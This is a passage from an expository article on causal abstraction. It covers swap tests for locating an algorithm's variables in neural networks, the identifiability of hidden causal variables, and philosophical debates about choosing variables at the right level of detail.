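3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

They consider only swaps that use values arising from real inputs, as researchers do in practice.

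A layer with two neurons illustrates the idea of the proof. We number the inputs and choose a map that turns the layer's activity for input 7 into the pair (7, 7), and its activity for input 12 into (12, 12). We then declare that the first number holds B₁. This is trivially true, because the number identifies the input, and anyone can work out B₁ from the input.

Swapping B₁ from input 12 into input 7 gives the pair (12, 7), which no input produces by itself. The map has to turn this pair back into some pattern of activity, and we can choose which. We work out the algorithm's answer for input 7 with B₁ from input 12, find an unused pattern that makes the network give that answer, and assign it to (12, 7). We do the same for every other swap. We can't run out of patterns, because the swaps fit in a numbered list, while the patterns that lead to each answer are too many for even an infinite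 list. The network passes every test, but only because we have written the algorithm's answers into the map.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and their activities are exact real numbers, though real computers round numbers off. The third can fail because some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary. Because of the fifth, the theorem implies only that if a network can add, swap tests with unrestricted maps can't tell us how. It doesn't imply that a network that can't add uses an algorithm for addition.

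### Networks with random weights

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as flexible maps and compared them with rotations.

The first task was to compare two pairs, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the swap accuracy for B₁ and B₂ fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that these variables are easier to find earlier in the network. With flexible maps, the accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80% even in untrained networks with random weights.

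They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Maya and Leo found a coin. Leo gave it to", where the answer is "Maya". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two largest models learned the task. But with flexible maps, swap accuracy was 100% in untrained models of every size. The table shows the results for the largest model.

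| Map | Names in the test | Random weights | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Also used to train the map | Perfect | Near-perfect |
| Rotation | Also used to train the map | Lower | Near-perfect |
| Flexible | New | No match found | Perfect |
| Rotation | New | No match found | Fairly high |

A model that can't do the task can score 100% because the test counts only runs with a swap, and the map can supply the answer in those runs. When the model had random weights, the map worked on new sentences but not on new names, so it had probably learned how to handle particular names.

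Flexible maps sometimes failed. One algorithm for the pairs task keeps a copy of the first object and does everything else in a single step, and its swap accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on 1,000 swaps, it reproduced over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million swaps it never got above 55%. A map that memorises the answers may exist, as the theorem implies, but be too complicated to learn.

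The most direct evidence against unrestricted maps comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. Suppose P, Q and R are each true or false, and the answer is "yes" if Q is true and at least one of P and R is true. We can calculate this as "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" or as "Q and (P or R)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second. With rotations, the correct formula had perfect swap accuracy in each network, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. With flexible maps, both formulas scored perfectly or almost perfectly in both networks.

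The flexible maps had hidden a real difference. The test is less informative about rotations because the researchers trained each network to keep the intermediate results in separate groups of neurons, where they are easy to find with a rotation.

### Does a stone run every program?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem for physical objects in general. They attacked the view that an object runs a program whenever we can match its states to the program's states. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures. On this view, if we label three of them "one", "two" and "three", the stone counts to three, and with different labels it runs any other three-step program.

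Many philosophers replied that this matches only what actually happened, and that an object runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. David Chalmers added that the object must have parts that affect each other as the parts of the program do. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem about networks as a stronger version of the old argument, because it holds even under these demands. Its map gives the right result for every swap, including those nobody makes. The theorem is weaker in another respect, because it requires the network to perform the task already, while the old argument doesn't require the stone to do anything useful.

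Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some reversible map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. Anyone who has the map can control the network by setting the algorithm's variables, and on a theory like Woodward's, such control is much of what we want from a causal explanation. But they argue that a true claim about implementation may explain very little, because we usually want to predict what the system will do in new cases as well as understand the ones we have tested.

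Their example is a child who can do the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does it by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when one pair is made up of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A map that lists a code for every familiar input can't support this prediction, because it has no code for the arrows.

Suppose another child works out whether the first pair matches, but finds the final answer in one step from all four objects. These two results determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible map turns her method into the first child's. She implements the same algorithm in the minimal sense, although she never compares the second pair separately. Geiger and colleagues think we might reasonably refuse to explain her success by saying she represents whether the two faces match.

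Their reply fits the experiment with names, where the maps for random networks failed on new names. They also cite work by Jing Huang and others, who used only linear maps and found that locating a network's variables helps to predict its answers to altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. But more than one map can pass a test on new cases. In the trained language model, a rotation and a flexible map both worked on new names.

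### Many explanations of one small network

We might hope to get a unique explanation by allowing only groups of whole neurons, with no rotations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

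Both of the candidate algorithms they tried had perfect swap accuracy, and each matched several different groups of neurons. They then worked in the other direction, looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. They found many, and each had several consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

Two explanations of a system can both be right if they answer different questions or describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled this out by fixing the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying it. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

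XOR is an especially hard case for uniqueness because its four possible inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source. A richer task would provide more tests, but also more algorithms to choose from. Méloux and colleagues suggest that if we want an explanation only for prediction and control, it may not need to be unique.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Linear maps, which include rotations, are much less flexible than the maps in the theorem, but they can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but connect it to nothing later in the network, so it can't affect what the model writes.

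Let g be the activity of this neuron, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be the activity that controls the verb, −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". We can describe the model by g and n − g instead of g and n, just as we described employees by years of service and base pay. For "the man", g is −1 and n − g is 0. If we swap in g = 1 from "the woman" and keep n − g at 0, then n becomes 1 and the model writes "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, but only because we chose n − g as the other variable, and n has to change with g to keep n − g fixed.

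Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can create one if some direction in the network's activity separates the inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output, even if the network never connects the two. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can also create one.

Researchers have found parasite features in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In one test, they looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Llama 3.1 8B correctly gives 27 + 64 = 91. Swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable with rotations, but the more flexible map yielded one with high swap accuracy.

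They then deleted the two dimensions of activity that the map used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model therefore seems to depend very little on these dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Similar maps could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible method of addition would do.

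Aleksandar Makelov and others had already raised a related problem in 2024, warning that a swap can work through directions that normally have no influence on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that a genuine variable may lie partly in such directions, so a result that involves them isn't necessarily spurious. Sutter and colleagues look instead at where the network's ordinary activity lies. For a genuine variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the activity for each kind of input already lies in the region that produces the matching output. For the parasite features they studied, the activity for both kinds of input lies in a region where the output stays the same, and the swap moves it out of that region.

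### Which limits have independent support?

The way networks work gives some support to linear maps. Each layer mostly takes weighted sums of the activities in the layer before, so if a linear map can find a variable, later layers can probably use it too. Rotations also became more accurate as the language model learned its task, while flexible maps were highly accurate from the start. Sutter and colleagues (2025) find this suggestive but admit that they can't turn it into a formal argument for linear maps.

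Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols in a way that linear maps can't separate. When Geiger and colleagues wrote, nobody had found a causal variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that the map between a network and an algorithm isn't unique, and defines a network's representations with linear maps that can't lengthen any pattern of activity. This would exclude parasite features that depend on amplifying a small difference, but not all parasite features, because rotations don't lengthen anything and so are still allowed.

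We could instead allow any map but penalise complicated ones. Researchers have tried this with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activity, but they never agreed on how to balance simplicity against accuracy.

Tests on new inputs and deletion tests have better support, because they don't assume that a network stores its variables in any particular form. New inputs expose maps that have memorised answers, and deletion can reveal variables that the network doesn't need. A map that passes both tests is more credible than one that only has high swap accuracy, but two different maps could still pass both.

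Whether a map is linear also depends on how we describe the network. If we recorded the cube of each neuron's activity, we would lose no information, but different maps would be linear. In a network, we have a reason to use the activities themselves, because the next layer adds them up. With brain scans or sea temperatures, we don't have the equations, so we would need another reason to prefer one scale.

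## Can the variables be recovered from data?

With photographs or brain scans, we might hope to recover the right variables from the data themselves. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most research on causality takes the variables as given. They call the task of discovering variables from detailed measurements causal representation learning.

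Causal feature learning groups measurements by their effect on a chosen target. Causal representation learning instead assumes that a few hidden causal variables generate the measurements. Suppose a camera photographs a greenhouse that has a thermometer on the wall. V₁ is the light level and V₂ is the temperature, which rises with the light. Together they determine the thousands of pixels in each photograph, X:

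X = f(V₁, V₂)

Researchers call f the mixing function. A researcher who sees only the photographs wants to recover the hidden variables and the causal graph that connects them. Recovering the variables requires learning to undo f, which is possible only if different combinations of light level and temperature always give different photographs, so researchers usually assume that f has an inverse. They then ask whether the variables are identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions determine them up to stated ambiguities.

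### Why observation isn't enough

Suppose two hidden variables are independent, and both have a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We can rotate them through any angle θ to get two new variables:

- W₁ = V₁ cos θ + V₂ sin θ
- W₂ = −V₁ sin θ + V₂ cos θ

The joint density of V₁ and V₂ is proportional to exp(−(v₁² + v₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change, so W₁ and W₂ are also independent normal variables with a variance of 1. If V₁ and V₂ explain the photographs with the mixing function f, W₁ and W₂ explain them just as well with a function that undoes the rotation and then applies f. More photographs therefore wouldn't help distinguish the two pairs of variables.

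Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that this problem does not arise for linear mixing functions if the hidden variables are not normally distributed. Suppose both variables are equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so their joint values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° turns it into a diamond. The new variables are dependent, because W₂ must be 0 whenever W₁ is at its maximum. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to find the original variables, up to order and scale.

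This doesn't work if the mixing function can be non-linear. We can stretch each of the two variables until it has a normal distribution, rotate the pair, and then squeeze each result back into the range from −1 to 1. The new variables are independent and fill the square evenly, but each is a mixture of both originals. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if any mixing function is allowed.

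*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes an absurd consequence of using independence alone to identify hidden variables. For any two variables, we can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. With height and weight, we could use a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are evenly spread at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and this percentile therefore qualify as the two hidden variables, but by the same argument, weight also qualifies as one.

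*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for machine learning. No method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the models and the data. A disentangled representation describes an image with a few numbers that each stand for a separate feature, such as an object's colour or size.

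When the hidden variables affect each other, we can also replace them with their outside influences. In the greenhouse, we replace the temperature with the heat that comes from sources other than light. The arrow between the variables disappears, as it did when we replaced total pay with base pay, and the photographs stay the same.

### What experiments add

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that experiments can remove most of this ambiguity. The experiments are perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes and draw its value from a new distribution. For example, a thermostat could hold the greenhouse at a randomly chosen temperature, whatever the light level.

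Their main theorem covers any number of hidden variables, n, and makes these assumptions:

1. The researcher knows n.
2. The hidden variables have a causal graph without cycles and independent outside influences, and they satisfy faithfulness.
3. The mixing function is smooth, has a smooth inverse, and is the same in every dataset.
4. The probability densities are smooth, and every combination of values is possible.
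5. For each hidden variable, there are two datasets in which a perfect intervention changes that variable alone, using a different distribution in each. The researcher knows which datasets form a pair, but not which variable they concern.
6. As the variable increases, the ratio of its two densities always rises or always falls, and its slope is never zero.

Any model that meets these assumptions and reproduces all the datasets must have the right variables and graph, except that the variables may be in a different order and on different scales. The conversion between scales can be non-linear, as long as it is smooth in both directions. For example, the model might use the temperature plus its cube instead of the temperature.

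To see how the proof works, suppose the thermostat draws temperatures from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 in the first dataset and 1 in the second, in units that make both variances 1. How common a photograph is depends on how common its light level and temperature are, and on how much f stretches or compresses the values around them. Only the distribution of temperatures differs between the datasets, so everything else cancels when we divide one density by the other. If v is the temperature when photograph x was taken, then:

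p₂(x) / p₁(x) = exp(−(v − 1)²/2) / exp(−v²/2) = exp(v − ½)

A photograph taken at a temperature of 2 is about 4.5 times as common in the second dataset as in the first. We can estimate this ratio without knowing what the photographs show, and use it to recover the temperature up to a change of scale. In any other model that fits the data, the same ratio must depend on a single variable, so that variable must be a rescaled temperature. The same argument applies to light, because the temperature responds to light in the same way in both datasets of that pair. We can then find the arrow from light to temperature by checking that the two are still dependent when we set the light at random.

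If there are only two hidden variables, one passive dataset and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover them, unless the distributions match in a finely tuned way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated 50 such systems. The model with the right graph and the right intervention targets usually fitted the data best, and it was the only one that reliably recovered the hidden variables.

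They also prove that no intervention can determine the order or the scales, and conclude that we can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention on a recovered variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* suggests that this conclusion may be too pessimistic. We can take "set the recovered variable to 3" to mean any suitable action after which the recovered variable equals 3, and then check the model's prediction.

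### Less precise experiments

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, object that researchers who don't yet know what the variables are can hardly change them one at a time. Even if they could, they might be unable to stop a variable's causes from affecting it. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore consider datasets in which every equation may change, as long as the graph and the mixing function stay the same. For linear models with linear mixing and mostly non-normal outside influences, they prove that the graph can be recovered exactly from as many datasets as there are variables, if the datasets differ enough, although some variables remain mixed with their causes.

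Suppose we photograph the greenhouse with several kinds of glass, which change how strongly light warms the air. In dataset k, the temperature is V₂ = aₖV₁ + e₂. For any number c, we can define a new variable, V₂′ = V₂ + cV₁, which satisfies:

V₂′ = (aₖ + c)V₁ + e₂

This equation has the same form as the original, so we can't determine from the data whether the second variable is V₂ or V₂′. But no single value of c makes aₖ + c zero in every dataset, so we can't remove the arrow as we did with base pay. We can therefore infer from the variation between datasets that there is an arrow, but not exactly which variable it points to.

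A third variable can help. Suppose a vent opens when the air is warm and doesn't respond to light, so that V₃ = bₖV₂ + e₃. If we rewrite this with V₂′, we get:

V₃ = bₖV₂′ − cbₖV₁ + e₃

An arrow now runs from light to the vent, and its strength is always −c times that of the arrow from V₂′. The theorem assumes that the strengths don't keep a fixed ratio, so only the true temperature fits, up to its scale. The vent's position can still be mixed with the temperature.

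A variable can be mixed with one of its direct causes if that cause also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this "surrounded-node ambiguity" is unavoidable with such data. The ambiguity remains even if each dataset changes the equation for only one variable, as long as that variable still depends on its causes. In simulations with five to ten variables, their algorithm recovered the whole graph about 80% of the time.

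### Which variable did the experiment change?

The theorem about perfect interventions assumes that each experiment changes one hidden variable. Suppose we replace the thermostat with a heater that runs at a random power, regardless of the light level. The temperature still depends on the light, so this isn't a perfect intervention on temperature. But it is a perfect intervention on R = V₂ − aV₁, the part of the temperature that doesn't come from light, where a is now the same in every dataset. This is because the heater gives R a new distribution that doesn't depend on the light.

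If we use the thermostat, the theorem lets us recover light and temperature, with an arrow between them. If we use the heater, we recover light and R, with no arrow. The greenhouse, the camera and the passive photographs are the same in both cases. We recover the variables that the experiments changed one at a time, so we can't use the theorem to decide which variables we should have changed.

Inferring what an experiment changed from its results can shield a causal model from refutation. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* illustrates this with a dialogue between Sofia, who believes that A causes B, and Omar, who tests her claim. Sofia predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1, so Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries something else and A keeps its usual distribution,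 she says that her prediction was right. She accepts an action as the intended intervention only if it gives the result she predicted. Someone who believes that B causes A could defend that view in the same way.

The article then asks whether a better rule could decide which actions count as which interventions. It lists four requirements that all seem reasonable:

1. If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
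2. An action can't count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as a certain intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
4. An action that creates dependences ruled out by the graph doesn't count as an intervention.

If a rule meets all four, no experiment can ever contradict the model. Suppose an action counts as setting the temperature, but its results differ from the model's prediction. By the fourth requirement, the results are consistent with the graph. Some other intervention in the model, perhaps one that changes every equation, therefore predicts them exactly. By the first requirement, the action counts as this other intervention, and by the third, it still counts as setting the temperature. But the model predicts different results for the two interventions, which violates the second requirement.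 (The proof applies to any action that changes the distribution of the variables.)

We therefore have to give up at least one requirement. We could drop the first and accept only perfect interventions. Suppose LDL and HDL cholesterol are independent with equal variances, and a score for heart disease is 2 × LDL − HDL, plus noise. In passive data, each extra unit of total cholesterol goes with an extra half unit on the score. But if a drug raises everyone's LDL by one unit, the total rises by one and the score rises by two. A defender of the model could say that the drug also changed how heart disease depends on the total. If only perfect interventions count, they can't say this, and the experiment shows that the model is wrong even if nobody has heard of LDL or HDL. However, we might also reject a sensible model because some action changes two variables at once.

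Another option is to count only the simplest way to carry out an intervention. In the article's example, someone can go to any of three places on the left or three on the right. Two of the places on the left give a reward and the third gives a penalty, so a model based on random choices predicts a reward two thirds of the time for going left. If the simplest action is the least specific one, going left means choosing among the three places at random, and the model is right. But if the simplest action is the one with the fewest steps, going left means going to the nearest place, which gives the penalty, so the model is wrong.

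These problems also limit how we can use recovered variables. We may learn from experiments that change one variable at a time, but later take actions that change several at once. To rely on the model, we need assumptions about every action we might take, not just those in the data. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* therefore defines a causal representation relative to a list of interventions and a rule for recognising them. Many sets of variables can meet this definition, including a useless one whose only variable is always zero.

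### Starting from actions

*Phenomenological Causality* tries to avoid the circle by defining causation in terms of a given set of elementary actions. X causes Y if the set contains only two types of action: those that change X but not the relation between X and Y, and those that change the relation but not X.

In one example, a child releases a ball at some point on a sloping track, and sensors measure its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to release the ball higher up, which changes the starting points but not how speed depends on them. Moving the sensors changes that dependence without affecting where the ball starts. So the starting point causes the speed. To make speed look like the cause, we would have to change both the child and the sensors in ways that happened to match.

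Even when the elementary actions are fairly obvious, the direction of causation can depend on circumstances. Suppose we record the total amount of food that some rabbits eat and the amount per rabbit. If there is plenty of food, adding rabbits changes the total but not the amount per rabbit, while giving them an appetiser changes both. By the definition, the amount per rabbit then causes the total. If food is short, adding rabbits changes the amount per rabbit but not the total, while providing more food changes both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

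Another example extends the earlier container of red and blue balls to a long series of colours. We can convert a ball of one colour into the next or back, and we can add or remove balls of the first colour. If we could add or remove balls of the last colour instead, every arrow between the colours would reverse. The article accepts this result, although it means the arrow between two colours depends on what we can do to a third colour.

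The article doesn't explain what makes an action elementary, beyond suggesting that physics might help measure how complex an action is. It also distinguishes how to choose variables from what counts as an intervention on one of them, and mainly addresses the second question.

### Models in which every partition is a variable

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, propose a framework in which we don't have to choose a list of variables. A factored space is a finite set of states made by combining independent factors, as the results of two coin tosses combine into four states. Any function of the state is a variable, so every partition of the states defines one. A model can therefore include a gas's temperature along with the energies of its molecules. An ordinary causal graph generally can't include both a summary and its details without violating faithfulness,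 as we saw with total cholesterol.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Garrabrant and colleagues use histories to define two relations:

- X and Y are structurally independent if their histories have no factors in common.
- X comes before Y if Y's history includes every factor in X's history.

Suppose the factors in the greenhouse are the light level and R, the heat from other sources, each with a few possible values. Light and R are structurally independent of each other, and both come before the temperature because it depends on both. Temperature and R are both variables in this model, so we don't have to choose between them.

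A variable's history can grow when we learn something. If we know that two coins match, we can infer how the second landed from the first, so the first coin's history now includes both factors. With histories defined this way, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are statistically independent given Z for every choice of probabilities for the factors. This extends the standard theorem about d-separation to variables that are functions of one another.

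Structural independence excludes numerical coincidences. Let M record whether the two coins match. If the second coin is fair, the first coin tells us nothing about M. But they aren't structurally independent, because the first coin is part of M's history. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, a match is slightly more likely when the first coin lands heads. (The article makes the first coin unfair instead, but that wouldn't create a dependence.)

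The framework doesn't define interventions, so we can use it to infer that light comes before temperature, but not to predict what a thermostat would do. It also takes the states and factors as given. Every probability distribution fits a trivial model with a single factor, in which two variables are structurally independent only if one of them is constant. The same distribution may also fit many other models.

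The four states of two coins, for instance, can come from three pairs of factors: the two coins, the first coin and M, or the second coin and M. If both coins are slightly unfair, M isn't independent of either coin, so only the two coins fit the data as factors. If both are fair, all three pairs fit equally well, but they order the coins differently. If the factors are the two coins, neither coin comes before the other. If they are the first coin and M, the first coin comes before the second. If they are the second coin and M, the second coin comes before the first.

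## Does the right choice of variables depend on the purpose?

The results of tossing two fair coins fit three sets of variables equally well, and more tosses wouldn't help us decide between them. We might still have reason to prefer one set because it suits our purpose.

Woodward treats the choice of variables as a matter of fitting means to ends. If we want causal explanations, which on his theory tell us what would happen under interventions, some variables will serve us better than others. His criteria include these:

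1. Each variable should be a clear target for intervention. Total cholesterol isn't, because we can set it in ways that have different effects. Dong notes that Hernán, Taubman and VanderWeele also adopt this rule.
2. We should be able to set each variable to any of its values, whatever the values of the others. A model that contains LDL, HDL and their total breaks this rule, because any two of them determine the third.
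3. The relations between the variables should be stable, meaning that they still hold when background conditions change.
4. The model should need few arrows.
5. Where possible, we should be able to measure and change the variables in practice.

The second criterion depends least on our goals, since it is largely a matter of logic. The first depends on which effects we want to study. In one version of the cholesterol example, total cholesterol was a clear target for studying heart disease but not for studying Disease 1.

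Whether a causal relation counts as stable depends on which conditions matter to us. In an example of Woodward's, a genetic mutation usually causes dyslexia. The mutation has a large effect on whether a child learns to read if schools do nothing to help dyslexic children, and a much smaller effect if schools treat dyslexia. Someone predicting next year's results in schools that offer no help can rely on the large effect, but someone planning to reform those schools can't assume it will stay the same.

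The fifth criterion depends on our abilities, though these aren't arbitrary either. Woodward points out that the physics of gases explains why we can control a gas's pressure but not many other quantities we could define. *A model-based approach to the problem of variable choice* puts more weight on practical limits and argues that researchers should justify their variables by the measurements, data and modelling techniques available to them.

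### Neither too specific nor too general

Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. It seems better to say it pecked because the card was red than because the card was scarlet, since it would have pecked at any other shade of red. The philosopher Stephen Yablo used this example in 1992 to introduce proportionality, the idea that a cause should include just enough detail to account for its effect. Woodward's version requires the values of the cause to match the values of the effect, so that changing one always changes the other.

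*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that this requirement doesn't pick out the right level of detail. The pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled it or stimulated its brain, so we have at least three explanations to compare.

| Why the pigeon pecked | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The card was scarlet | A cyan card |
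| The card was red | A card of any other colour |
| There was a red card, food, a tickle or brain stimulation | None of these |

All three meet the requirement, because each cause has two values and switching between them changes whether the pigeon pecks. We can rule out the first by also requiring a cause to cover as many as possible of the conditions under which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck. But this also favors the third explanation over the second, because the third covers more of these conditions. By the same standard, "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake" would explain a shortage of rabbits better than "more foxes" alone, though we would learn little from the list about what happened to the rabbits.

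Preferring stable relations is not enough to solve this problem because, as Franklin-Hall points out, we can build background conditions into the variable. A red card makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light to see it, while food may do so only if the air carries its smell, so the long list relies on more background conditions than the red card does. But if we include all these conditions in the variable, the cause becomes, in effect, "any circumstances in which the pigeon would peck". This relation is perfectly stable and covers every case, but it explains almost nothing.

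Franklin-Hall concludes that we need some limit on what can count as a variable. We could allow only metaphysically natural properties, but this adds little if we learn which properties are natural by looking at the variables scientists use. We could also appeal to human interests, as the philosopher John Campbell does in preferring variables that we can currently control. It is easier to change people's behaviour by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which may be a reason to explain behaviour psychologically. In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall proposes looking for the causes that do the most to make an event stable relative to the amount of detail they include.

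Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that Woodward's theory already favours the middle explanation. "Red rather than another colour" contains all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan" and also covers the other colours. The long list omits the fact that changing only the card's colour would have stopped the pigeon from pecking. For all we learn from the list, someone might have been tickling the pigeon, in which case a blue card would have made no difference.

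Blanchard's reply depends on how we describe the options. He treats tickling as separate from the card's colour because a pigeon can have both a red card and a tickle. But suppose an experimenter always gives the pigeon exactly one stimulus, and we use a single variable to record whether it is a red card, a blue card, food or a tickle. The four values then exclude one another, as scarlet and crimson do. "A red card, food or a tickle, rather than a blue card" now includes everything in "a red card rather than a blue card", so Blanchard's reasoning would favour the longer list.

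The best level of detail also depends on the question. Blanchard thinks the full list would be a good answer to "Why do pigeons peck?", although it is a poor explanation of why this pigeon just pecked.

### Grouping causes by their value to us

*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, by David Kinney and David Watson, builds a person's goals into the method. The causal partition merges causes only if they have exactly the same effects. Kinney and Watson argue that this rule separates some states that we should merge. They also argue that the matching rule for effects merges too many states.

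They give an invented example of someone deciding whether to smoke. Each cell in the table gives the probability of dying at a certain age, followed by how much the person values that outcome.

| Choice | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke Marlboro | 2.6%, −950 | 25%, 1,100 | 69.8%, 2,100 | 2.6%, 2,150 | 1,772 |
| Smoke another brand | 2.4%, −990 | 25%, 1,050 | 70.2%, 2,050 | 2.4%, 2,145 | 1,729 |
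| Don't smoke | 0.1%, −1,000 | 5%, 1,000 | 94.8%, 2,000 | 0.1%, 2,050 | 1,947 |

Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under intervention:

EU(c) = Σ_e P(e | do(c)) u(c, e)

The two kinds of smoking have slightly different effects, so the causal partition separates them. But neither is the best choice, so someone who only wants to know what to do can treat both as "smoking". Kinney and Watson's method, pragmatic causal feature learning, merges two causes if both maximise expected utility or if neither does.

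In every row, dying before 50 is exactly as likely as dying at 90 or over. The original rule for effects would therefore merge these two outcomes, although nobody would regard them as equivalent. The pragmatic rule merges outcomes only if the person values them equally under every choice, so it keeps these two separate.

It may also be necessary to separate causes with identical effects if their costs differ. In the earlier café example, pictures of cake and pie each had an 80% chance of bringing the customer in, and plain signs had a 20% chance. Suppose the café earns £10 from a visit, and the pie picture costs £1 a day more to display than any other sign. The cake is worth £8 a day on average, the pie £7 and a plain sign £2. The pragmatic rule separates the cake from the pie, and groups the pie with the plain signs because none of them is the best choice.

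The new variable has only two values, "best" and "not best", which is all the owner needs to make this decision. But if the cake picture gets lost, the owner will need the original causal partition to tell that the pie is far better than a plain sign, because the new variable labels both "not best".

Kinney and Watson compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated cases. The cause could be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and a hidden variable influenced both the cause and the effect. In the observational data, the effect had the same probabilities whether the cause was −1 or 1, but the expected utility was 4.50 for −1 and 7.50 for 1. The values −2 and 2 led to different probabilities but had the same expected utility, 2.25. As expected, the original method merged −1 with 1, while the pragmatic method merged −2 with 2. At this stage, the pragmatic method merges only causes with equal expected utility. The full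 rule would also group −1 with −2 and 2, because 1 is the only best choice. The simulation confirms that the algorithms work as designed, but it doesn't show that either grouping is better.

Kinney and Watson also reanalysed the wind and temperature maps from the El Niño study for an imaginary agent who wants the sea to be very close to 26°C. The agent's utility is about 3 at that temperature and negative if the sea is 0.2°C warmer or colder. When they divided the winds into four groups, only one stood out, an extreme version of the westerly winds that go with El Niño. They conclude that this agent strongly dislikes El Niño and is fairly indifferent to other weather patterns. They used only one preferred temperature, so we don't know how much the groups would change with another.

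They also prove a counterpart of the Causal Coarsening Theorem for expected utility, so we can run fewer experiments in the same way. It has a similar weakness, because exact ties in expected utility are also coincidences of measure zero, and so the theorem doesn't show that we can trust a tie when we find one.

Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method discovers nothing about the world and only repeats what the agent cares about. They reply that scientific discovery always serves some goal. The café example may also answer the objection more directly, since the owner knows how much a visit is worth but has to learn from data which signs attract customers.

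### How much detail do people want?

People also have to choose a level of detail when they describe causes in everyday life. In *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), Kinney and Lombrozo propose that we prefer simple descriptions unless they lose information we need. They tested this in six experiments with 2,364 participants.

They measure how much a cause C tells us about an effect E, in bits, by:

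I(C; E) = Σ_{c,e} q(c) P(e | do(c)) log₂[ P(e | do(c)) / P(e) ]

Here q(c) is how often we make each intervention. The information lost by merging values of the cause is the difference between this quantity before and after merging.

In the first experiment, 450 people read about experiments on invented insects, mushrooms or rocks. In the insect version, 70% of larvae in warm, dry tanks developed blue wings, compared with 1% in cold tanks. The figure for warm, humid tanks varied from person to person. Participants then rated how good it would be to include certain claims in a summary, such as that a warm tank causes blue wings or that a warm, humid tank does.

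| Blue wings in warm, humid tanks | Information lost by omitting humidity | Claim with the higher average rating | People who rated the simpler claim higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 bits | Simpler | 36% |
| 85% | 0.01 bits | No significant difference | 21% |
| 98% | 0.06 bits | More detailed | 10% |

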